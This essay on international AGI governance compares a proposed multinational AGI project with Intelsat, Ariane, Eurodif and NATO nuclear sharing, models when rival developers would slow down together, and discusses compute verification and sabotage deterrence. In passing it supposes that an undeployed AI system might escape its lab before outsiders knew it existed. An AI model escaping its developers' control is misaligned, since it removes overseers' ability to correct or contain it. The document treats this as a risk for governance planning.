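International organisations have a poor record of moving quickly. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) includes a survey of about 1,000 delegates, who rated organisations as worse at solving problems when they decided by consensus. Requiring more states to agree slows decisions, but it also makes it harder for a majority to exploit the rest. MacAskill proposes requiring wide agreement only for major decisions, but these include deployment. Claude Fable went from version 5 to version 5.2 between June and November 2026, and at that pace the founders would be voting on new models several times a year while competitors outside the project released theirs.

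Adding members also adds places the technology could be stolen from. A commenter on *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* thought it would be hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology spreading from a multilateral project, and that this alone might make the idea undesirable. The Five Eyes countries have long experience of sharing secrets, but the four chip-supplying founders are outside that alliance. A government project might still guard its weights better than today's companies do, but if it kept complete copies in nine countries, all nine would have to guard them well.

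China is the hardest case. MacAskill assumes that the United States wouldn't accept it as a founder, and he leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Even if China bought all 23 points for sale, those and its reserved share would give it only about 24% of the votes, and it would need more than a third to block a major decision. It would also have no say in the founders' test. In exchange, it would have to stop training frontier models on its own. A government that fears American domination would have little reason to accept.

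If China stayed out, the project could make China more afraid. A coalition with the leading labs, most of the chip supply chain and much larger training runs would be more threatening than the United States alone, and the ban on AI trade would look like an attempt to keep China behind. Beijing could respond by forming its own bloc, perhaps with countries that relied on Chinese open-weight models. MacAskill hopes that a longer lead would let the project slow down at dangerous moments. But in the race model, a state that is far behind may gamble on speed even when the leader pauses, unless it greatly fears a catastrophe.

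The allies' votes might reassure China slightly, since eight other governments could object if Washington wanted to use the AI for conquest. They would do more to protect the allies, and perhaps Americans too. MacAskill argues that if one member became authoritarian, the others could resist. But a single project with a monopoly on AGI would be a greater prize for anyone who took it over. He lists concentration of power among his doubts, and has become more hesitant about the idea since he first wrote about it. He now thinks it more likely that a software-driven intelligence explosion would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment.

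### A project run like CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, gives each member state one vote and usually tries to reach consensus. If the nine founders ran an AGI project this way, any five could win an ordinary vote. Each would have a Banzhaf index of 11%, so New Zealand would have as much formal power as the United States. MacAskill's founders' test already applies this principle to major decisions, but a CERN-style project would extend it to the budget, staff and daily running of the data centres.

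Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that CERN is a poor model because AGI would be used mainly for commerce, whereas CERN does basic science. CERN's members can publish their findings without losing much. If an AGI project published its weights, it would give rivals the technology it was meant to control. If it kept them secret, its members would have to agree on who could sell the products and who could use them in weapons.

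In ITER, the international fusion project, the European Union has about 45% of the votes, while China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States have about 9% each. The EU therefore needs at least one partner even for a simple majority. Cutting the American share of votes in an AGI project from 52% to 45% would give the other members some power over everyday decisions too. ITER also shows that the United States and China can share a technology project, but nobody expects an experimental fusion reactor to give its owner a decisive military advantage.

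The United States would be unlikely to accept an equal vote. It wanted weighted voting in the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, and stayed out when it didn't get it. An AGI project without the United States or China could draw on less than a fifth of the computing power installed since 2022. It would then be the Airbus for AGI that the allies had threatened to build, which would add another competitor to the race.

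## What earlier shared projects did to national ones

Since the 1940s, leading states have offered partners shares, votes or protection as alternatives to national programmes for satellites, nuclear fuel and nuclear weapons. If such offers make states less likely to build their own, the partners that accepted them should have built less.

### Intelsat

In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements setting up Intelsat, which would own a single global system of communications satellites. Members put up capital and paid to use the satellites, and in return they received a share of the profits and free access to the technical data. MacAskill's proposed AGI project would use weighted votes modelled on Intelsat's.

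Votes depended on how much long-distance telephone traffic each member was likely to send. According to Forethought, this included domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, which helped the United States because of places like Hawaii. The United States began with a little over 60% of the votes, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5%.

Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the vote. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States also had to win over at least one European country. But on budgets, contracts and launches, the extra share needed fell to 8.5% if members hadn't agreed after 60 days. The United States and those three countries could then outvote Europe. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

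The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival satellite system, but they knew their technology wasn't good enough. They settled for the best terms they could get and a promise to renegotiate. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so Europe could expect a stronger position in the later talks. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and took management of the system away from the American company Comsat.

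Europe's votes in Intelsat brought it little work, because Intelsat awarded contracts on price and quality, and American companies were well ahead on both. Firms outside the United States got none of the spending on the first generation of satellites, 3% on the second and 6% on the third, according to the declassified CIA memo *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970).

France and West Germany were charter members of Intelsat, yet in June 1967 they agreed to build two communications satellites of their own, called Symphonie. The CIA thought they wanted to catch up in aerospace technology, win more Intelsat contracts and gain political standing. By 1970 the project's cost had risen from $40 million to almost $130 million and the first launch had slipped from late 1969 to mid-1973, partly because each country insisted on exactly half of the contracts.

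Symphonie still strengthened its backers' position inside Intelsat. The share of work on Intelsat's fourth generation of satellites done outside the United States rose to at least 28%, and the CIA saw some connection between this rise and Europe's growing skills. Washington had wanted a single global system with no regional competitors. But by December 1970, before either Symphonie satellite had flown, pressure from Symphonie's backers and others had led Intelsat's members to accept regional systems in principle, as long as these were technically compatible and did the global system no significant economic harm. A state may therefore start its own programme partly to get better terms in the shared one, as American allies might with an "Airbus for AGI".

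The Soviet Union never accepted Intelsat's offer during the Cold War. It made few international calls, so Intelsat's formula would have given it very little influence. In 1971 it and eight other socialist states founded Intersputnik, in which each member had one vote. Intersputnik stayed small mainly because most Soviet long-distance traffic was domestic, so its size isn't evidence that votes fail to satisfy members. The case does suggest that a rival power starts its own project when a shared one offers it only a minor role.

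Intelsat kept a near-monopoly of international satellite links for more than a decade. Domestic systems began to compete with it in the 1970s, and regional ones, such as Eutelsat in Europe and Arabsat in the Middle East, in the 1980s. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001. The shared system discouraged members from building a second global network, which would have been expensive and largely redundant, but they still built satellites once they were able to.

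Like Intelsat, a shared AGI project would have unequal votes and an American leader, but the leader's advantage might grow with time. If so, a promise to renegotiate later would be worth much less to the other members than it was to Europe in 1964. Armed forces could run separate satellites for their secret traffic, whereas one AI model might serve both a bank and an air force.

### Did American launch conditions lead to Ariane?

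Intelsat's members could build their own satellites but could not reliably launch them without American rockets. *The genesis of Ariane 1*, published by ArianeGroup, which makes the Ariane rocket, attributes the whole programme to this dependence. In its account, the United States refused to launch the Symphonie satellite without a "draconian non-compete clause", so Europe decided to build its own launcher.

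The United States used launches as leverage. In September 1965 President Johnson approved a policy against helping other countries to develop communications satellites outside Intelsat. One American memo in the National Archives warned that if Europeans thought Washington was launching a Canadian satellite wholly independent of Intelsat, Washington could not deny them the same help. When Symphonie's managers asked for launches in 1968, NASA offered to sell them if both sides agreed that the satellites were experimental. The managers took this as a refusal to launch anything commercial.

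The terms then became harder to meet. In October 1970 American officials said that they would launch a European regional satellite unless Intelsat found against it. The Europeans took this to mean a two-thirds vote against, so the support of 26 of Intelsat's 77 members would have been enough to secure a launch. Four months later, after lobbying by Comsat and the American aerospace industry, the American government said that two-thirds would have to vote in favour, which raised the number Europe needed to 52.

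But Europe had wanted its own rocket before this happened. The European Launcher Development Organisation began work in 1964, a year before Johnson's policy, and Symphonie's designers planned from the start to launch it on the organisation's Europa II rocket. Europa II failed in November 1971, and its sponsors cancelled it in April 1973. On 31 July 1973 ministers from ten countries approved its replacement, which became Ariane.

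In June 1974, eleven months after the decision to build Ariane, France and West Germany signed a contract for American launches of the Symphonie satellites, on the condition that the satellites remain experimental. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* describes the permitted uses as experimental and humanitarian. This condition came too late to have caused the decision to build Ariane, but the conditions NASA suggested in 1968 and the change of terms in 1971 could have contributed.

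Two former heads of the French space agency disagreed about how much the American launch conditions contributed to Ariane. André Lebeau thought that Europe would never have approved Ariane if the Americans had sold the two Symphonie launches without special conditions. Hubert Curien said only that Symphonie "helped" to bring about the decision, according to Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications*. Curien's version fits the negotiations better, because the American conditions gave France a good argument but it also had to offer its partners something. Only France and Belgium supported a European launcher throughout. Britain preferred to buy American launches, and West Germany had lost interest after Europa II failed. Both joined in 1973 as part of a bargain in which West Germany got to lead work on Spacelab, a laboratory for the American space shuttle, and Britain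 got a maritime satellite.

Ariane first flew on 24 December 1979, according to ESA's *Thirty-five years of Ariane*. Intelsat had already placed an order, which Via Satellite dates to 1977. Europe had built Ariane because it feared depending on the United States for launches, and by the mid-1990s the rocket was the strongest competitor to American launchers, with most of the world's commercial launch market.

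A country that controlled rockets could decide whether others used satellites they had designed themselves, and advanced chips play roughly the same role for AI models. Ariane's engineers chose proven technology on purpose, and after six years of work it was still good enough to sell. An AI programme would lack that advantage, because nobody would want a model that took six years to match today's best.

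### Eurodif and the missing fuel

Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope that most reactors need. Enrichment raises the proportion to 3–5% for most power stations and to about 90% for bombs. A country that can enrich uranium for power stations can also learn to enrich it for bombs, so a share in a foreign plant looks like a good way to supply fuel without spreading the technology.

Eurodif was a jointly owned uranium enrichment plant at Tricastin in France. Its partners financed it and bought its fuel, but France operated it under French law and kept the technology to itself. Iran held an indirect 10% stake, through its 40% share of a company called Sofidif, which owned 25% of Eurodif. Barzashka, in *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, found the same ownership shares in an American report from 1977. Iran's stake was half of the 20% that Bostrom uses to illustrate a cap on any one country's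 share of an AGI company.

Sources disagree about when Iran joined. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* lists it among the founders in 1973, while Nephew and Clawson (2025), in *An "Enrichment Consortium" Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma*, say it bought Sweden's 10% in 1974. Iran gives the date as 1975. The later dates are more likely, because the bargain that led to Iran's stake began in February 1974. Auffant (2022), in *Oil for Atoms*, uses French archives to describe how the shah offered to trade oil for nuclear reactors when the French government was desperate for both oil and exports.

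France agreed to build 5,000 megawatts of nuclear power stations in Iran and to supply their fuel. The shah lent $1 billion towards the Eurodif enrichment plant, which entitled Iran to buy 10% of its output, and in 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment. The shah intended to have a national programme as well as the stake. In March 1974 he announced plans for nuclear capacity that he hoped would exceed 20,000 megawatts within a couple of decades, and Iran's new atomic energy organisation was responsible for the whole fuel cycle, from uranium to waste.

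Iran caused the first break. After the 1979 revolution, the new government had little interest in nuclear power. It cancelled the agreement and stopped paying just as the plant was starting up. Iran then demanded its loan back with interest, while French companies claimed compensation for the contracts it had cancelled.

By 1991 Iran wanted the fuel after all. In July its foreign minister went to Paris to settle the dispute and, at the last moment, asked for enriched uranium. France refused, according to French newspaper reports cited in the Los Angeles Times article *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. Iran had no working nuclear power station, and France had just announced that it would sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Arms Control Today reports that France also maintained that the old contract had expired in 1990.

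The two governments settled at the end of the year. Iran received $1.6 billion for the loan and interest, but American prices had nearly tripled since 1974, so the money bought much less than the original $1 billion would have then. Iran kept its shares, but on worse terms. A spokesperson for the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) said the 1991 agreements gave Iran no access to technology and no right to take enriched uranium. By 2007 France had also stopped paying Iran's dividend because of United Nations sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme.

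Iranian officials have used this history to justify making their own nuclear fuel. In August 2005, when Iran restarted its plant for converting uranium into the gas used in enrichment, it listed the obstruction of its rights as a shareholder among its grievances. Its note appears in *Communication dated 1 August 2005*, a circular from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Six weeks later, in a longer statement reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication du 12 septembre 2005*, Iran complained that it had never received a single gram from Eurodif and argued that this "bitter experience" obliged it to make its own fuel. In 2010 Iran told the IAEA that France was also still holding 50 tonnes of its natural uranium under a separate contract.

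The claim about the single gram is true but leaves out a lot, including Iran's own cancellation. The September statement also says that Iran badly needed the uranium for a research reactor that made medical isotopes. According to the same document, the reactor first ran on fuel enriched to 93% and later on fuel enriched to just under 20%. Eurodif made low-enriched fuel for power stations, so its normal product wouldn't have worked in that reactor.

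Iran's plans to make its own fuel began under the shah, before France's refusal. Nephew and Clawson say that Iran now buys Russian fuel for its power station at Bushehr but calls its own enrichment a necessary backup. They think it also wants to keep the option of a bomb. A reserve of fuel in Kazakhstan under IAEA supervision hasn't persuaded Iran to stop enriching. When American negotiators reportedly proposed a regional enrichment consortium in May 2025, Iran still cited Eurodif as proof that it couldn't rely on foreign suppliers. Israel and then the United States bombed its enrichment sites the following month.

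Eurodif gave Iran a real grievance and an effective public argument, but probably not its main reason to enrich uranium. It is still the closest precedent for foreign shareholding in an AI company. France refused to supply Iran with enriched uranium once it distrusted the Iranian government, and a host with AGI would probably treat a distrusted shareholder the same way, so the states most afraid of losing access would also be the most likely to lose it.

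A second enrichment company, Urenco, kept its partners much happier. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands created it in 1971 under a treaty that gave all three access to the technology, and it built plants in each country. None of them later developed a separate enrichment industry for its power stations. But sharing the technology also made it easier to steal. A. Q. Khan, who later led Pakistan's enrichment programme, took centrifuge designs from Urenco and eventually supplied them to Iran. The designs helped Iran do without foreign suppliers, which Eurodif had given it reason to distrust.

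### Britain and the wartime bomb

The original Manhattan Project was partly a shared project. Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Britain contributed scientists and research, and neither country was to use the bomb without the other's consent. This gave Britain a veto over the bomb's use, which is stronger than a weighted vote. In 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration after the war.

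Congress didn't know about America's wartime promises of atomic cooperation with Britain when it passed the McMahon Act in August 1946, which made it illegal to share atomic secrets with any foreign country. British ministers decided in January 1947 to build their own bomb. In 1948 Britain gave up its right to veto American use of the bomb in return for a limited exchange of information, and it tested its first bomb in October 1952.

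Britain would probably have sought its own bomb even without the American cut-off. Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, wanted one with a Union Jack on it because he resented how American officials spoke to him. But the cut-off removed any chance that Britain would settle for a share. Cooperation resumed in 1958, once Britain had shown that it could build a hydrogen bomb, and Britain later bought American missiles to carry its warheads. As with Symphonie, a partner got better terms after it had built its own.

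Of these cases, this one has the most direct lesson for an AGI treaty. A president secretly made a promise that a later Congress, acting in good faith, made illegal to keep. An ally offered a vote in an American AI project would therefore want Congress to approve the terms openly, though even that wouldn't bind a future Congress.

### Sharing bombs without giving up control

From the 1950s the United States stationed nuclear weapons in allied countries. Under NATO's nuclear sharing, some allies provide aircraft and train pilots to drop American bombs in a war. Only the United States can arm the bombs, and its president must release them, but the host government can refuse to let its pilots fly. American experts estimate that in the early 2020s about 100 of these bombs were in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, none of which has built its own nuclear weapons.

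From 1960, American officials promoted a Multilateral Force that several NATO members would have owned jointly. In its later form, it would have had 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles, with each crew drawn from at least three countries. The allies would have shared the cost and the decisions, but the United States would have kept a veto over firing.

West Germany was the only large ally keen on the Multilateral Force. Britain disliked the plan, and France rejected it. In January 1963 Charles de Gaulle turned down an American offer of Polaris missiles tied to the force, and remarked that whoever holds a monopoly naturally thinks it is the best possible system. The Soviet Union objected fiercely to any German role in firing nuclear missiles. Johnson stopped pressing for the force at the end of 1964. In 1966 NATO instead set up a Nuclear Planning Group, where allies could discuss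 how to use the weapons without owning them. The end of the Multilateral Force also made it easier to agree the Non-Proliferation Treaty with Moscow.

West Germans wanted to take part in the force because it would make them safer, and the Soviet Union opposed it for the same reason. China might likewise oppose an AGI project that the United States shared with its allies.

France had meanwhile built its own nuclear force. It was working on a bomb by the mid-1950s, and the case for one grew stronger during the Suez crisis of 1956, when American pressure forced Britain and France to abandon their invasion of Egypt. France tested its first bomb in February 1960. De Gaulle doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris. A vote in a shared force could not have removed that doubt, because the president would still have decided whether to use the weapons.

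### Guarantees and threats

West Germany faced the Soviet army directly and had at least as much reason for doubt, yet it never built a bomb. South Korea did not build one either, although it began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s. One explanation is that American protection made a bomb unnecessary. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found that states with a guarantee from a nuclear power were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons.

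The political scientist Gene Gerzhoy disputes this explanation for West Germany in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015). He finds that West German leaders persistently doubted the American guarantee and wanted their own deterrent. In 1957 and 1958, they planned to develop nuclear weapons with France and Italy, until de Gaulle ended the scheme. Gerzhoy argues that West Germany gave up seeking nuclear weapons because the United States threatened to withdraw its military protection. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969.

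Some invented numbers help to separate the two explanations. Suppose an ally thinks it has an 80% chance of staying safe under an American guarantee. Having its own bomb as well would raise that to 90%, but the ally counts the cost of the bomb as equal to five percentage points of safety. It should build, because 90 minus 5 is 85, which is still more than 80. But if building meant losing the guarantee, and a bomb alone offered only a 60% chance, the ally would end up with 55 after the same deduction, so it should not build.

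In this example, protection alone doesn't stop the ally from building a bomb, but the threat of losing that protection does. The threat works only while the ally trusts the guarantee. If its confidence fell from 80% to 50%, it would do better with a bomb, even if it had to defend itself alone.

South Korea's behaviour fits this fairly well. In 1971 President Nixon withdrew about 20,000 American troops, roughly a third of the total, despite South Korean protests. President Park Chung-hee feared that the rest would follow, so he began work towards a bomb and arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials threatened South Korea's nuclear financing and its wider relationship with the United States, including military protection. Seoul cancelled the French plant in January 1976. Interest in a bomb revived when President Carter proposed to withdraw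 American ground forces, which he never fully did.

Gerzhoy adds that the ally must believe it will keep its protection if it complies, or it gains nothing by complying. The Fable 5 shutdown of June 2026 could not work as this kind of threat, because it hit every foreign customer whatever their government had done. If Washington wanted to stop allies building frontier AI by threatening to cut them off, it would first have to convince them that they would keep access if they complied.

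Nuclear restraint is also easier to enforce than restraint on AI. A bomb programme earns no revenue and needs reactors or enrichment plants that inspectors recognise. A data centre has many ordinary uses, and an ally could plausibly say it was training a model for its hospitals. American protection against invasion might still give the United States enough leverage, but using it to stop South Korea from building a language model would be much harder to justify than using it to stop South Korea from building a bomb.

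### Seven cases and two judgement calls

The table sets out what each partner had, whether the leading state or host let it down, and what it did.

| Partner | What it had | Let down? | Built its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain, wartime bomb** | Joint research and a right of consent | Yes, in 1946 | Yes |
| **Western Europe in Intelsat** | About 30% of the votes | Yes, over launches | Yes |
| **Iran in Eurodif** | An indirect 10% share | Yes, in 1991 | Yes |
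| **France in NATO** | American protection | Arguably, at Suez | Yes |
| **South Korea** | American protection | Arguably, in 1971 | Began, then stopped |
| **West Germany in NATO** | American protection and bombs on its soil | No, but threatened | No |
| **West Germany and the Netherlands in Urenco** | Shares, technology and plants at home | No | No |

Partners that felt cheated by a shared project usually built a national one. The most satisfied partners had the technology itself on their own soil, as in Urenco, the uranium enrichment consortium. Money made little difference to any partner, and voting rights were most useful to those that could already threaten to leave.

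The pattern is weaker than it looks because it depends on how France and South Korea are classified. If France counts as let down and South Korea doesn't, all four partners that were let down built a bomb and the other three didn't. If being let down had no effect, a split this clean would occur by chance only once in 35 times. But France had started work on a bomb before Suez, and South Korea did lose a third of its American troops. If both classifications are reversed, three of the four partners that were let down built a bomb, and so did one of the other three. A pattern at least that strong would occur by chance 13 times in 35.

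Even these odds assume that the cases are independent, but West Germany appears in three of them and the United States was the leading power in five. Cause and effect may also be reversed. France refused Iran fuel partly because it suspected what Iran might do with it, so the refusal may have been as much a result of Iran's ambitions as a cause of them. Historians also tend to write about partnerships that ended in a quarrel or led to a new rocket, because states that took a share, were satisfied and never thought about building their own leave little to study.

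None of the seven involved a technology that could speed up its own development. Britain tested its first nuclear weapon six years after the McMahon Act, and Europe took about as long to build Ariane. A state that discovered during an intelligence explosion that its share or vote was worthless might have only months to respond, so it has more reason than any of these partners had to start its own programme before that happens.

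## When rivals would slow down together

Rivals that don't trust each other with shares or votes might still agree to slow AI development so that safety work can keep up (pacing), or to halt it completely (a moratorium). Either agreement will last only if each side fears a disaster more than it wants a lead, can see early if the other speeds up, and can respond in a way that leaves a cheater worse off.

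Two treaties from 1972 show how much arms control depends on being able to detect violations. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet missile defences, and each side promised not to interfere with the satellites the other used to check compliance. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and took the radar down. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it and then ran a secret germ weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. The West learned how big the programme was mainly from defectors. An AI agreement would face both situations, because a gigawatt data centre is about as hard to hide as the radar, while a better training method is easier to hide than a germ laboratory.

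### A race between capability and safety

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when restraint can last. Their model has two firms, which each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. Safety, meaning how far alignment research has come and how ready institutions are, advances at a fixed speed, *g*, which is slower than a racing firm's.

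Nobody is in danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety has reached. Once it goes further, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good, and this risk may grow as the gap widens. Stopping development doesn't remove the risk straight away, because existing models stay dangerous until safety catches up.

Until then a firm earns e^(α*A* − β*B*), where *A* is its own capability and *B* is its rival's. The number α measures how much a firm's own progress helps it, and the smaller number β measures how much its rival's progress hurts it. If both firms slow from racing to the pace of safety, each loses (1 − *g*)(α − β) of profit growth, because it gives up some of its own progress but its rival does too. A firm that slows alone loses more, (1 − *g*)α. The firms' choices depend on how the risk compares with these two losses.

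Suppose α is 40% a year, β is 30%, and safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. Slowing together then lowers annual growth by 5 percentage points, and slowing alone lowers it by 20. For simplicity, assume the risk is the same however far capability is ahead of safety.

If the risk is below 5% a year, the firms race, because each would do better by always racing than by always pacing, even if it were certain that the other would pace. Between 5% and 20%, either racing or pacing can last, so the firms face a trust dilemma over time. Above 20%, pacing is still stable, but universal racing breaks down because a firm in the lead gains by slowing even if its rival doesn't.

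Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, because firms give up less growth by slowing down when the safe pace is close to racing speed. If safety advanced at 0.8 of racing speed, the boundaries would fall to 2% and 8%, and a 10% risk would rule out universal racing. A government that wants a pacing agreement could therefore begin by funding safety research, which it can do without anyone else's consent. Fudenberg and Koh caution, however, that if the risk starts at zero and rises steadily with the gap, the racing outcome can persist even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms.

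With the same figures and a 10% risk, two evenly matched firms that had already got ahead of safety would stop and wait only if safety could catch up within about 2.3 years. If it needed longer, the lost growth and the danger of waiting would make it better to keep racing. Rivals that put off an agreement until the danger is obvious may by then no longer find a pause worthwhile.

The form of pacing that Fudenberg and Koh construct would be hard to defend in Washington because it requires the leader to let its rival catch up. The leader slows or stops, either immediately or after one more burst of development, while the firm behind keeps racing until it draws level. Fudenberg and Koh also find cases in which two firms would earn more by taking turns to develop beyond the safe level than by pacing, so an arrangement that suits both firms isn't always safe.

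### From firms to states

The players in the model are firms that maximise profit. Fudenberg and Koh suggest only in a footnote that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

If the rivals are states rather than firms, a disaster should matter more to them, since a firm in the model loses only its profits. This makes pacing easier. States also care more than firms about their relative position, so β would be closer to α. In the example, if β rises to 38%, the loss from slowing together falls from 5 points to 1, but the loss from slowing alone stays at 20. Two bitter rivals would therefore gain more from a joint slowdown than two ordinary competitors would, but neither would find it easier to start one alone.

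In the model, nobody can win the race outright. A leader earns more for as long as it leads, but it can't disarm its rival or stop it from developing. Capability also grows at a steady rate, with no intelligence explosion. A government that expects to gain a decisive strategic advantage would therefore reject a joint slowdown at risks that would persuade a profit-maximising firm to accept one. The model is a better guide to the present, when leads last for months and nobody can yet turn one into domination.

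### Hidden capability

Labs use models internally before they release them, so rivals see progress late. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay, *L*, between developing a capability and deploying it, and assume that a rival learns of the capability only when it is deployed. If a firm races in secret for a year at twice the safe speed, its lead when the rival finds out equals half a year of progress at racing speed. The rival then races too, but it can't catch up.

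At a risk of 10% a year, and with future profits discounted at 20% a year, secret racing is worth 20 − 15e^(−0.05*L*) years of today's profit, where *L* is the delay in years. With no delay, secret racing is worth 5 years of profit, the same as open racing, while pacing is worth 6.7. Secret racing becomes worth more than pacing when the delay exceeds about 2.4 years. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of risk.

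| Risk of disaster a year | Racing together is worth | Pacing together is worth | What can last if nothing is hidden | Longest delay that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7.7 | 6.7 | Only racing | None |
| 6% | 6.3 | 6.7 | Either | 5 months |
| 8% | 5.6 | 6.7 | Either | 16 months |
| 10% | 5.0 | 6.7 | Either | 28 months |
| 25% | 2.9 | 6.7 | Only pacing | Any |

The figures for α, β and the discount rate are invented, so the months in the last column mean little by themselves. The table is more useful for showing that rivals need less from inspections when they fear a disaster more, which agrees with the thresholds of Roussel and colleagues.

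The real limits are probably tighter than those in the model, where a hidden system brings no benefit and poses no danger until its developer deploys it. A real system could help build its successor before deployment, so the developer's secret lead would grow faster than the delay. The system might also escape before anyone outside the lab knew it existed.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing internal progress, for example by letting in an "embedded evaluator" such as METR, a research group that assesses frontier models and the risks from AI agents inside the labs. This would shorten or remove the delay. American labs might accept an evaluator from METR, but the Chinese government is unlikely to trust an American group's reports on American labs, or to let that group into Chinese ones.

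### What inspectors could check

To slow down together, rival states would need a way to inspect each other's AI work without exposing its secrets. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Ben Harack and colleagues examined how each side could confirm that the other was complying with several possible agreements. They are fairly hopeful about verifying rules for large-scale AI, provided governments invest in the tools beforehand. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, covers AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips and describes six largely independent layers of checks. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. An inspector who missed a violation at one layer could catch it at another. Baker and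 colleagues warn that engineers have yet to build or stress-test some of the technology.

**Chips** are the natural thing to count because so few factories can make them. If inspectors know how many each factory has made and where each one went, they know roughly how much computing power a state has. But the count has to be nearly complete, and today it isn't. Smugglers have moved large numbers of chips into China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Chinese factories also make chips, which no one outside China counts.

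Data centres are visible from space if they are big enough. The draft treaty for MacAskill's international project limited each training run outside the project to 10²⁷ computing operations. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and spends 40% of its capacity on useful work would do about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. A 100-day run at the limit would therefore need about 290,000 such chips and, at 1.4 kilowatts each with cooling, about 400 megawatts. A satellite could find a site that size, and the local grid operator would almost certainly notice its power use.

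A state could cheat by spreading the same run over a year, which would take 80,000 chips and 110 megawatts. It could also split those chips among several sites that each looked like an ordinary cloud provider's. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, two years after the treaty, a run an eighth of the size would produce an equally capable model, using 36,000 chips for 100 days and about 50 megawatts. The limit would have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites.

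Inspectors can't identify a training run from outside a data centre, because the building gives off the same heat whether its chips are training a model or serving customers. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check what the chips have been used for. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights it was holding, and the owner would keep a log of every training run. Inspectors would take chips at random, read the fingerprints, and re-run short stretches of the logged training to see whether they produced matching weights.

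Inspectors could check just a small sample of the chips. If a state were secretly using 1% of its chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time, whether the state owned 100,000 chips or ten million. But inspectors can only sample chips they know about, so they would miss a hidden data centre entirely. The fingerprints are therefore of little use without a good count of chips.

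A limit on training runs would also miss much of what drives progress. Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI suggest that most research computing goes to other work, much of it experiments too small to reach any likely threshold. An agreement to advance at a shared pace would have to cover those experiments too, or accept that each side would keep learning how to build the next model faster. Inspectors could probably verify a ban on very large runs before they could verify that two countries were advancing at the same moderate speed.

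### Deterrence by sabotage

Detecting a rival's cheating helps a state only if it can respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the only punishment is that the race resumes. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a harsher punishment, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Under MAIM, if a state tries to dominate the world with AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, and because every state expects this, none tries.

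Spies would first find out how far the project had got, and insiders or hackers might then covertly corrupt its training data or weights. If that failed, a rival could openly attack the power supply or the data centre's computers and, as a last resort, bomb the site. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that states already have much of this ability, so MAIM describes the great powers' current situation, whether they like it or not. To make it safer, they recommend that governments explain in advance what they would do and when, build large data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough to avoid attacking by mistake. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the threat of sabotage also supports cooperation in *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

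The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but a state would lose far less from sabotage than from nuclear retaliation, so sabotage must be much more likely to succeed if it is to deter. Let the prize for a successful dash be 1, let *k* be the chance that sabotage stops it, and let *K* be what the dashing state loses if it is stopped. Dashing brings (1 − *k*) − *kK* on average, compared with 0 for holding back, so holding back is better only if *k* is above 1/(1 + *K*). In a nuclear retaliation, a state might lose ten times what it could win, and a chance of about 9% is then enough to deter it. A state that would lose only its data centres, worth perhaps a quarter of the prize, is deterred only if the chance of being stopped is above 80%. Its rivals could achieve that with, for example, a 90% chance of noticing the dash in time and a 90% chance of then stopping it. If world domination is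 worth a hundred times as much as the data centres, the required chance of stopping the dash rises to 99%.

Sabotage therefore has to work nearly every time, but it hasn't in the past. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. A state can copy model weights to another site far more easily than it can replace a centrifuge.

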